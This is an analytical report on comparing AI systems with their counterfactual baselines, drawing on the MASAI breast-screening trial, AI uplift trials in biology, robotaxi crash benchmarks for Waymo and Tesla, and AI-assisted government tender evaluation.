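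In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five written cases and scored their decisions about managing the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to +15) and about 1 point higher than the doctors using it (roughly −7 to +9).

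If the margin were five points, GPT-4 alone would count as no worse than unaided doctors but would fail the same test against doctors using GPT-4. The failure would be due to the wide interval, not a lower average score. Written cases also measure judgment rather than harm to patients. A newer model would probably do better alone, but it might also give doctors better advice, so the baseline set by doctors assisted by AI can rise as AI improves.

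### RAND's argument against waiting

The main objection to a strict baseline is that people get hurt while a regulator waits for something better. Zipper (2026), who is sceptical of this argument, says it implies that rules hindering automated cars "are effectively killing people".

Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves made the best-known version of the argument in 2017. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compares a policy of allowing automated cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, their model does not predict the future. The user has to supply assumptions about:

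- how much people will drive, and how automated cars will change that
- how the safety of ordinary cars will change
- when automated cars will arrive and how widely they will spread
- how safe automated cars will be at first, and how quickly they will improve
- whether owners can upgrade the cars they already have

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

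| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer than humans | 2035 | Before release |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. At best, the two policies led to similar numbers of deaths, but this required automated cars to improve rapidly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle start-up, and stated that neither he nor his companies influenced the report.)

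A rough calculation shows why that premise matters so much. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without automated cars. If the cars do 10% of the driving and are 10% safer than humans, they prevent this many deaths a year:

40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400

If they do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer, they prevent many more:

40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 28,800

Mediocre cars therefore save few lives directly. Releasing them early helps mainly if it brings forward the years when most cars are excellent. If each year of waiting delays that period by a year, waiting leads to an enormous number of additional deaths. If developers could make the cars just as good by the same date using small fleets, and customers then adopted them quickly enough to catch up, the only additional deaths would be the few hundred a year that the early cars would have prevented.

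Waymo's record is evidence that large safety gains don't require mass deployment. Its cars achieved the 92% reduction in injury claims over 25.3 million miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. But they operate in a few mapped areas, and a car that anyone can buy and take anywhere may need much more experience. Waymo also had to carry passengers on public roads before anyone could measure its rate of fatal crashes. Its record supports allowing small fleets early and expanding them as the evidence improves, more than it supports either of RAND's two scenarios.

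Despite their headline numbers, the RAND researchers were cautious about releasing cars that are just better than the average driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their conclusion that doing so "may be too permissive given social expectations", and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives.

### Koopman's reply

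Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, rejects average deaths as the only test. His *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* answers the industry's "saving lives" argument without naming the RAND report. He imagines that every American car becomes automated overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would rightly refuse to call this a success.

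Koopman instead proposes a set of minimum requirements. These include that a vehicle should be no worse than comparable human drivers on average, should avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would, and should not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. A company cannot make up for failing one requirement by doing very well on another. But Koopman does not ask for perfection, and he sees no reason to delay a vehicle once it meets every requirement.

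If the only options in the school example were 40,000 deaths a year without the cars or 10,000 with them, it would be better to accept the cars. The example is persuasive because there is an obvious third option, making the cars stop at red lights. A rule that forced the company to fix this fault before expanding could save most of the children as well. The law on alternative designs uses the same reasoning, which works best when the fault is identifiable and the repair is quick. It does not justify a long delay while engineers look for faults that nobody has found.

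Another objection is that a drug trial with as many deaths as automated driving "would surely have been halted", in the words of an author whom the security writer Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. But drug trial monitors look at whether patients on the new drug are dying more often than patients in the control group, not just at the number of deaths.

### Do people demand more of machines?

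Surveys suggest that most people would not be satisfied with a self-driving car only slightly safer than the average driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents tolerated the two equally only when self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

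Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*, ran three studies with 4,566 people in total. They attributed the high safety demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will see a robotaxi of average safety as less safe than their own driving. Many of these people overestimate their skill, but part of the demand is reasonable because the average includes drunk drivers.

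Public demand alone does not show which standard is right, especially since the people who would die during a delay have no say in the survey. But it can affect how many lives a policy saves. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. Something similar happened to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators believed it had withheld information, and General Motors later closed the service, though Waymo continued to expand.

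### When is it worth holding out for something better?

Suppose a backlash would delay widespread use of excellent cars by five years, and a stricter standard would reduce the chance of a backlash from 30% to 10%. The stricter standard then avoids an average of one year's delay:

(0.3 − 0.1) × 5 = 1

Leaving aside the few lives saved by the early cars, the stricter standard is worthwhile if it delays widespread use by less than a year. People who think backlashes are rare and brief, or that developers learn little from small fleets, should favour early release, while those who think one terrible crash could stop the industry for a decade should accept a longer wait.

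A regulator also needs to know whether refusing a system will bring about the better alternative. Take triage patients who would otherwise see a clinician, with 20 serious errors per 10,000. The model alone makes 15, and the model with a nurse makes 10. If the regulator refuses the model alone, the supplier may add the nurse, or it may leave the market and send the patients back to the clinicians. With a probability *q* that the supplier adds the nurse, the expected number of errors after a refusal is:

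10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 − 10*q*

This is below 15 only if *q* is more than one half. The supplier may well agree to add the nurse at £4 a case, but a regulator who demanded two specialists at £300 would probably be left with the clinicians.

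## What can controlled trials show about the counterfactual?

A controlled trial can measure how patients fare under each service, but a regulator can only guess how a supplier will respond to a refusal.

Each patient has two possible outcomes, one with the new system and one with the baseline, and nobody can observe both. If a coin toss decides who gets the new system, the two groups differ only by chance in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The control group's average outcome then estimates what would have happened to the other group without the system, which is the counterfactual:

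Average effect = average outcome with the new system − average outcome in the control group

The control arm is the baseline made concrete. In the Therabot trial, for example, it was a waiting list.

A trial that randomises individuals fixes how many people use the system, so it cannot show whether a free service would attract many people who would otherwise have sought no help. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns to measure that.

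### MASAI, a trial of AI in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out of the trial. After each mammogram, software randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI program Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms with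 scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7%. The radiologists saw the score and, for the riskier mammograms, marks on suspicious areas.

The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the best radiologists could not all choose the same group.

The baseline was therefore the existing process, and the new system was a radiologist with AI. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 39% of the women whose mammograms it had put in its most suspicious category. MASAI provides no evidence about AI working alone. Its lead author, Jessie Gommers, suggests using AI to relieve overworked radiologists, according to AJMC (2026).

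The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result, which the table combines with the earlier figures.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
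| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed.

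The trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Two more in the AI group would have raised the upper bound to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes.

The researchers had calculated that they needed 100,000 women. At the interval cancer rate they went on to observe, that was not many. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a system exactly as good as two radiologists would need about 300,000 women in each arm for a 90% chance of passing:

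10.5 × 0.00352 / 0.000352² ≈ 298,000

With 53,000 participants in each arm, a system that performed only as well as the control would have had about one chance in four of passing. MASAI passed because the AI group did better than the control group.

### Where the 20% came from

The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), justifies the margin by citing "the interplay of number of interval cancers and workload". The researchers were willing to accept some additional interval cancers to save radiologists' time. The registration doesn't explain why they chose 20% and not 10%.

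AI-supported screening saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women, a reduction of 44%. A 20% rise in interval cancers, the limit for this trade, would have meant 0.35 more per 1,000 women, or one more for every 2,600 readings saved. Whether that trade would be fair depends on what the radiologists would do with the time. If they used it to shorten the wait for women with symptoms, it might well be. The best estimate, however, is that interval cancers did not rise.

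A margin should also be smaller than the benefit of what the new system replaces. Suppose an old drug prevents 15 deaths per 1,000 patients compared with a placebo. With a margin of 20 deaths per 1,000, a new drug that does nothing would count as non-inferior. In MASAI, the AI mostly replaced the second radiologist. If removing that radiologist raised interval cancers by only 15%, an AI that contributed nothing would be within the 20% margin. MASAI had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, so it cannot show directly how much the second radiologist contributes.

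### Could the trial have detected a worse system?

Statisticians call a trial's ability to tell a good treatment from a worse one its assay sensitivity. Carelessness in an ordinary trial hurts the applicant because it hides the new treatment's benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help. For example, if patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look alike.

Some patients in a trial get the treatment meant for the other group. In MASAI, 368 women assigned to AI had an ordinary reading, mostly because the software failed, and 30 women in the control group had a reading with AI. MASAI analysed all women in the group to which they were first assigned. This preserves the benefit of randomisation but would hide a real difference if many women had switched, and fewer than 1% did.

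The choice of outcome is a bigger concern. Some interval cancers grow so fast that they were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and no reader could have found them. Suppose half are of this kind. A system that missed 30% more of the visible cancers would then raise the total by only 15%:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.15

Such a system would be within the margin, although it was much worse at the part of the job that depends on reading.

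In MASAI, screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (confidence interval 9% to 51%), which is the best evidence that the trial could detect differences in reading. A program that contributed nothing would be very unlikely to produce that result, so it largely resolves the concern about the missing one-radiologist group.

The higher sensitivity needs more care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group:

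338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment made the groups alike, the other 65 or so would probably have been found later or not at all. Finding a tumour that would never have harmed anyone raises a programme's measured sensitivity and leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the additional cancers were invasive and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring.

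### Does the baseline still perform as it once did?

When researchers test a new drug against an old one without a placebo group, they rely on earlier trials to show that the old drug works. They assume that it still works as well as it did in those trials, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. For antibiotics, this assumption fails when bacteria become resistant, as in the simulations of biocreep.

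Screening has a similar problem. Double reading by two radiologists is a respected baseline, but if today's pairs are overworked and miss more cancers than they used to, they are easier to match. Comparing the control group with other programmes gives a rough check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which double reading found 69.9–71.7% of cancers. MASAI's control group found 73.8%, so it does not look unusually weak, though the two countries' programmes may differ in ways that affect the figure.

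The same study describes a stronger possible baseline, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and AI acts as an independent third reader. This worked better than conventional reading in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD. A health service with enough radiologists might reasonably want to know whether one radiologist with AI is as good as two with AI, but MASAI does not show that it is.

The new system can change as well. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that, after the first 80,033 women, screening had found about 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group. In the full trial, the difference was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the program and coming to trust it, though chance could explain some of the change.

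The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions hardly differed for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that installs the newer version therefore relies on both MASAI and a comparison with the older version.

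### Trials of what a model adds

Random assignment also works for uplift trials, which Anthropic left out for Claude Opus 5. The baseline depends on what the control group may use. The trial measures marginal risk against a pre-AI baseline if the group has only ordinary internet search, and against a post-AI baseline if it may also use older models.

Two trials published in February 2026 used internet-only control groups and reached very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested hands-on laboratory work, while *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested work on a computer.

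| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control group could use | Search engines, databases and videos, and forums to read only, with AI blocked | Internet search, without AI tools or AI search summaries |
| Model group could also use | Leading models from three companies | Several leading models |
| Participants | 153 novices, randomly assigned | 10 novices who alternated between conditions and 47 who stayed in one |
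| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | About 17% accuracy with models, 5% without |

Zhang and colleagues describe people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, which is still large.

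The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot support a claim that the models were safe, because only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, again with an upper limit of 2.6.

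This was a superiority trial, which suits a scientist asking whether models are useful. A developer claiming that its model adds no material risk would need a non-inferiority trial with a stated margin.

The two trials also measured different things. Knowing what to do is a larger part of a computer task than of laboratory work, which also requires practised manual skill. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But models in that trial did seem to help people get further. The model group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, which comparing only completed tasks would not show.

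Even "internet only" can mean different baselines. One of Zhang and colleagues' eight sets of tasks showed no sign of uplift, with the model group scoring 0.53 and the control group 0.58. The researchers think this is because they had given everyone the key published paper. Someone who already has the right document may gain little from a model that is good at finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this comparison is weak evidence.

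Both trials used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. The trials may also understate what those older models could do. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that more practised users would have done better. A trial's evidence about what people can do with AI can therefore go out of date as users become more practised, even if the model stays the same.

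Few uplift trials have been as large as these. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier trials with 8 to 10 participants. They also report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials with novices, and that this finding contributed to the stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

A control group that secretly uses AI is contaminated, and the two groups become more alike. If using the model has the same average effect on everyone who uses it, the trial will show:

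Observed difference = true effect × (share using AI in the model group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose a model raises success by 12 percentage points and everyone in the model group uses it. If 30% of the control group uses it too, the observed difference falls to 8.4 points. If 90% do, it falls to 1.2 points, and a dangerous model looks almost harmless. Contamination of the control group therefore favours the developer in an uplift trial, as it favours the supplier in a non-inferiority trial.

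To prevent this, Hong and colleagues had participants work on the researchers' laptops and blocked AI sites and AI search summaries on both the device and the network. They also blocked messaging and email so that nobody could ask a friend. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI for help with the study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

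Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and logged all use of models on their own platform. They cannot rule out that people used AI elsewhere, but most participants in the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for a high score, so they had little reason to cheat.

Researchers who know what share of each group used AI can correct for contamination by dividing the observed difference in results by the difference in use. In the example, 8.4 / 0.7 recovers the 12 points. This works only if being assigned to a group affects results solely through use of the model. The usage figures may also be wrong, because people who broke the rules may not admit it. The correction also widens the confidence interval. If everyone in the treatment group and 90% of the control group use AI, the divisor is 0.1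 and the interval becomes ten times as wide.

Even perfectly blocking the control group's access to AI would not recreate the conditions of 2023. Many web pages now contain AI-written text, which helps the control group. But students used to asking a chatbot may be worse at searching without one than students were three years ago, which makes the model look more powerful than it is. Wei and colleagues' advice to test humans and models under comparable conditions is therefore hard to follow when the baseline is 2023.

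One way out is to let the control group use any model already available to the public. This removes most of the need for policing and answers a question about the next release that developers care about. But it makes the trial much larger. Suppose 5% of people succeed with internet search, 15% with existing models and 17% with the new one. For a 90% chance of detecting the 12-point difference from internet search, researchers need about 140 people in each arm. To detect the 2-point difference from existing models, they need about 7,000. (These figures use the earlier formula, with *p*(1 − *p*) in place of *p* because success is no longer rare.)

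With realistic numbers of volunteers, a trial against a post-AI baseline will therefore usually find no significant uplift, whether or not there is any. A trial with all three arms would at least stop a developer from reporting only the comparison that suits it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends comparing a model with "appropriate base cases" (plural) to decide whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial.

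### When nobody knows the right answer

In MASAI, biopsies and the cancer registry eventually showed which readings had been wrong. Many decisions have no such check. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a way to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when researchers lack a "ground truth", meaning a record of the correct answers. They work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Correct answers may be missing for four reasons:

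- Unknowable: nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have offended if released on bail.
- Delayed: a supplier's fraud may come to light only years after it won the contract.
- Expensive: three experts could spend five hours each on every application, but no organisation could afford it.
- Withheld: an organisation could measure its staff's errors but prefers not to.

MARIA replaces correctness with three kinds of relative measure. Predictability is whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. "Interaction dominance" is how well one system does against another in structured games, such as trying to change the other's mind. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict,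 the evaluators should call the systems incomparable.

That last rule is sensible, and stricter than adding everything into one score. The measures themselves are less convincing, because a system that gives every application three points out of five is perfectly predictable, and one that wins arguments may be persuasive but wrong. Chen and colleagues also assume that a more capable system could do more harm if nobody controls it, so it is unclear whether a higher benchmark score should count for or against a system.

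A result from MARIA, like other marginal claims, is only as good as its baseline. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing human process carries a tolerable risk, but acknowledge that people often accept such processes only because nothing has gone badly wrong or there is no better alternative.

### The Australian tender case

Lee and colleagues, who include four of MARIA's five authors, applied this approach to an AI system for evaluating government tenders. Two officials normally score each bid independently, and they discuss any large disagreement or refer it to a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials.

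The researchers made up 200 tender cases and had two human reviewers, and a human paired with an AI, assess them. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and the human and the AI 2.8%. The marginal risk was therefore −0.2 percentage points, and they concluded that the AI-based process could be safely adopted.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 cases is less than half a case. If each case counts as one independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the new process could be twice as inconsistent as the old one. The true interval may be narrower, because both pairs assessed the same cases and each case involves several scores.

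The researchers also set an acceptance threshold of 5%, which they define as a limit on the difference between the two processes. But they compare it with the new process's own rate, 2.8%. This turns a marginal test into an absolute one, and a process with a rate of 4.9% would pass despite being 63% more inconsistent than the humans. Using the threshold as defined would be even more lenient, because it would allow a rate of 8%.

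Chen and colleagues illustrated MARIA with a similar case, in which the human and the AI generally agreed less often than two humans did. Scores also shifted mildly in a way that might favour large suppliers. The agreement results differ between the two cases, and it is hard to say which is better without knowing which decisions were right.

### Can agreement stand in for safety?

Suppose two reviewers each make the wrong decision on 20% of tenders. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of tenders, which go to a third reviewer, and they are both wrong on 4%:

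0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Now suppose they make exactly the same errors. They never disagree, so nothing goes to the third reviewer, and both are wrong on 20% of decisions. Agreement has risen from 68% to 100%, each reviewer is as accurate as before, and five times as many bad decisions get through unnoticed.

A second reviewer is useful because it makes different mistakes from the first, so high agreement can be a warning sign. Lee and colleagues avoided training their system on past tender decisions because that would have inflated agreement, and MARIA includes a similar warning about shared data. This precaution is necessary but may not be enough, because a language model learns from human writing and could share the officials' weakness for a well-written bid from a bad supplier.

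Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. If the officials share a bias that the AI lacks, the AI will disagree with them more often because it is better. A study that scored AI by its agreement with unaided radiologists would have counted many of the additional cancer detections in MASAI as errors.

Agreement and consistency are still useful for finding problems. A system that changes its score when someone reorders the paragraphs of a bid is not ready for use, and a sudden rise in disagreement is a good reason to investigate. Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive checks for critical cases where the human and the AI disagree. This is efficient but misses the errors that the human and the AI share, so an organisation should also check a random sample of the decisions on which they agree.

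Because the tender researchers wrote the cases themselves, they could have planted known faults, such as a forged certificate or a price that doesn't add up, and counted how many each pair caught. They could also have added a deliberately bad reviewer, such as a program that scores bids by their length. If pairing a human with that program had produced about as much inconsistency as the other pairs, the test would have lacked assay sensitivity, and they could not have used the 2.8% to judge whether the AI was a competent reviewer.

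## How can the counterfactual be estimated without a trial?

No one randomly assigned trips to Waymo's robotaxis or to human drivers, so the robotaxis' safety record has no control group. Researchers have to construct a substitute from crash records, past decisions, simulations or expert judgment, and every substitute relies on assumptions that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

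A matched benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers in conditions like those the robotaxis face. Using this benchmark assumes that people would have crashed at the same rate if they had driven the robotaxis' miles.

Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with police records of passenger cars in the same cities, leaving out freeways.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
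|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals account for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes (about 183, 80 and 3) but not for uncertainty in the human rates. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because even this mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison.

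The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. Waymo's researchers found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. The newer data show the same 96% reduction, with 15 such crashes against a benchmark of 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169).

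The human baseline also needs to use the same unit as the fleet's crash rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi operator counts its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who used the lower figure would make a fleet of average safety look almost 80% more dangerous than human drivers.

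### Crashes that nobody reported

Suppose police records show 2 human crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi company, which has to report every scrape, has 3. The robotaxis look 50% worse. But if people fail to report 60% of their crashes, the true human rate is:

2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5

The robotaxis are then 40% better. The correction reverses the verdict without any change in how anyone drives.

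Waymo cites a federal estimate that Americans leave 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported. It therefore divides the recorded human rate of injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It doesn't correct for underreporting in the other two types of crash in the table, which probably makes those benchmarks too strict.

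Another way to make the records comparable is to discard robotaxi crashes that a human driver wouldn't have reported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

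The results for Waymo's driverless cars, over about 50 million miles, depend heavily on which crashes are included. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

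Teoh and colleagues use the middle row, where the confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% lower. The top row compares all robotaxi crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police.

The judgments are subjective, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate at about 203 crashes, which would mean the researchers wrongly discarded 139 of the 308 they left out, or 45%. Federal data mention police involvement in 16% of the discarded crashes across all companies. Adding back 16% of Waymo's discarded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% lower than the human rate.

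A more awkward problem is that the companies write the accounts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read similar accounts and checked its answers against separate data fields that companies fill in. According to those fields, the automated vehicle hit the other party in 26 crashes, but the model gave the same answer for only 7 of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their accounts. Human readers may resist such framing better, but they can't recover facts that the accounts leave out. IIHS researchers partly avoided the problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

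### Which streets, and who was in the car?

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS took their human crash rates from whole urban areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes to the IIHS rates shows how much the choice of area matters.

| City | IIHS human injury crashes per million miles | With Waymo's correction | Waymo's own benchmark |
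|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two benchmarks nearly coincide in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high. Geography probably explains most of the gap, because the San Francisco urban area includes many quiet suburbs, though the two sources also cover different years. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%.

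Waymo's weighting is the better choice in principle, because the counterfactual concerns the streets its cars actually used, but a large part of the San Francisco result depends on that weighting. Neither source can adjust for time of day, since human mileage data don't record it. Of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, both benchmarks understate how often human drivers would crash under the same conditions.

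Counting injuries also makes an empty car look safer, because it has no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles were empty. Jang finds that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones, but the driverless share was 44% when the vehicle had a passenger. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, because its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

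### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Jang avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of the rate. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes are also under-represented. This comparison can reveal where a system is unusual, but it can't show that the system is safe, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every kind as human drivers would have the same mix.

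Even the mix of crash types can mislead, because operators tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Federal data list 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. An analyst who took towing as a sign of severity would conclude that reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle are counted, no driverless crashes remain in the reversing category.

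### A badly matched comparison

Imagine a driver-assistance system that does nothing at all. People crash once per million miles on motorways and four times on city streets, and drive equally on both, so their average is 2.5. They switch the useless system on mainly on motorways, which account for 90% of its miles:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

The system appears to prevent almost half of all crashes.

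Critics have long objected that Tesla's crash figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, are not comparable with the national average. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, and gave the US average as one per 702,000 miles. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint was activated, while the national figure includes many milder ones. Its cars are also newer than average, and a human is supposed to supervise throughout.

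In an earlier set of Tesla's figures, cars using Autopilot had a crash rate about 43% lower than Teslas with only active safety features. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted the figures for the type of road, the difference shrank to about 10%. After a further adjustment for drivers' ages, the crash rate with Autopilot was about 11% higher. These results suggest that most of the advertised benefit could come from where the cars were driven and who drove them. They aren't good evidence that Autopilot is dangerous, because Goodall had to estimate both adjustments from sparse outside data.

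### When past decisions hide the outcome

Crash records show what happened to every driver, but a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. Triage has the same problem, since patients who go to hospital get tests that patients sent home do not.

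The obvious remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but this can be wrong if the judge jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a threat made in court. An algorithm tested only on released defendants could then seem safe even though it would free the people whom judges had good reason to jail.

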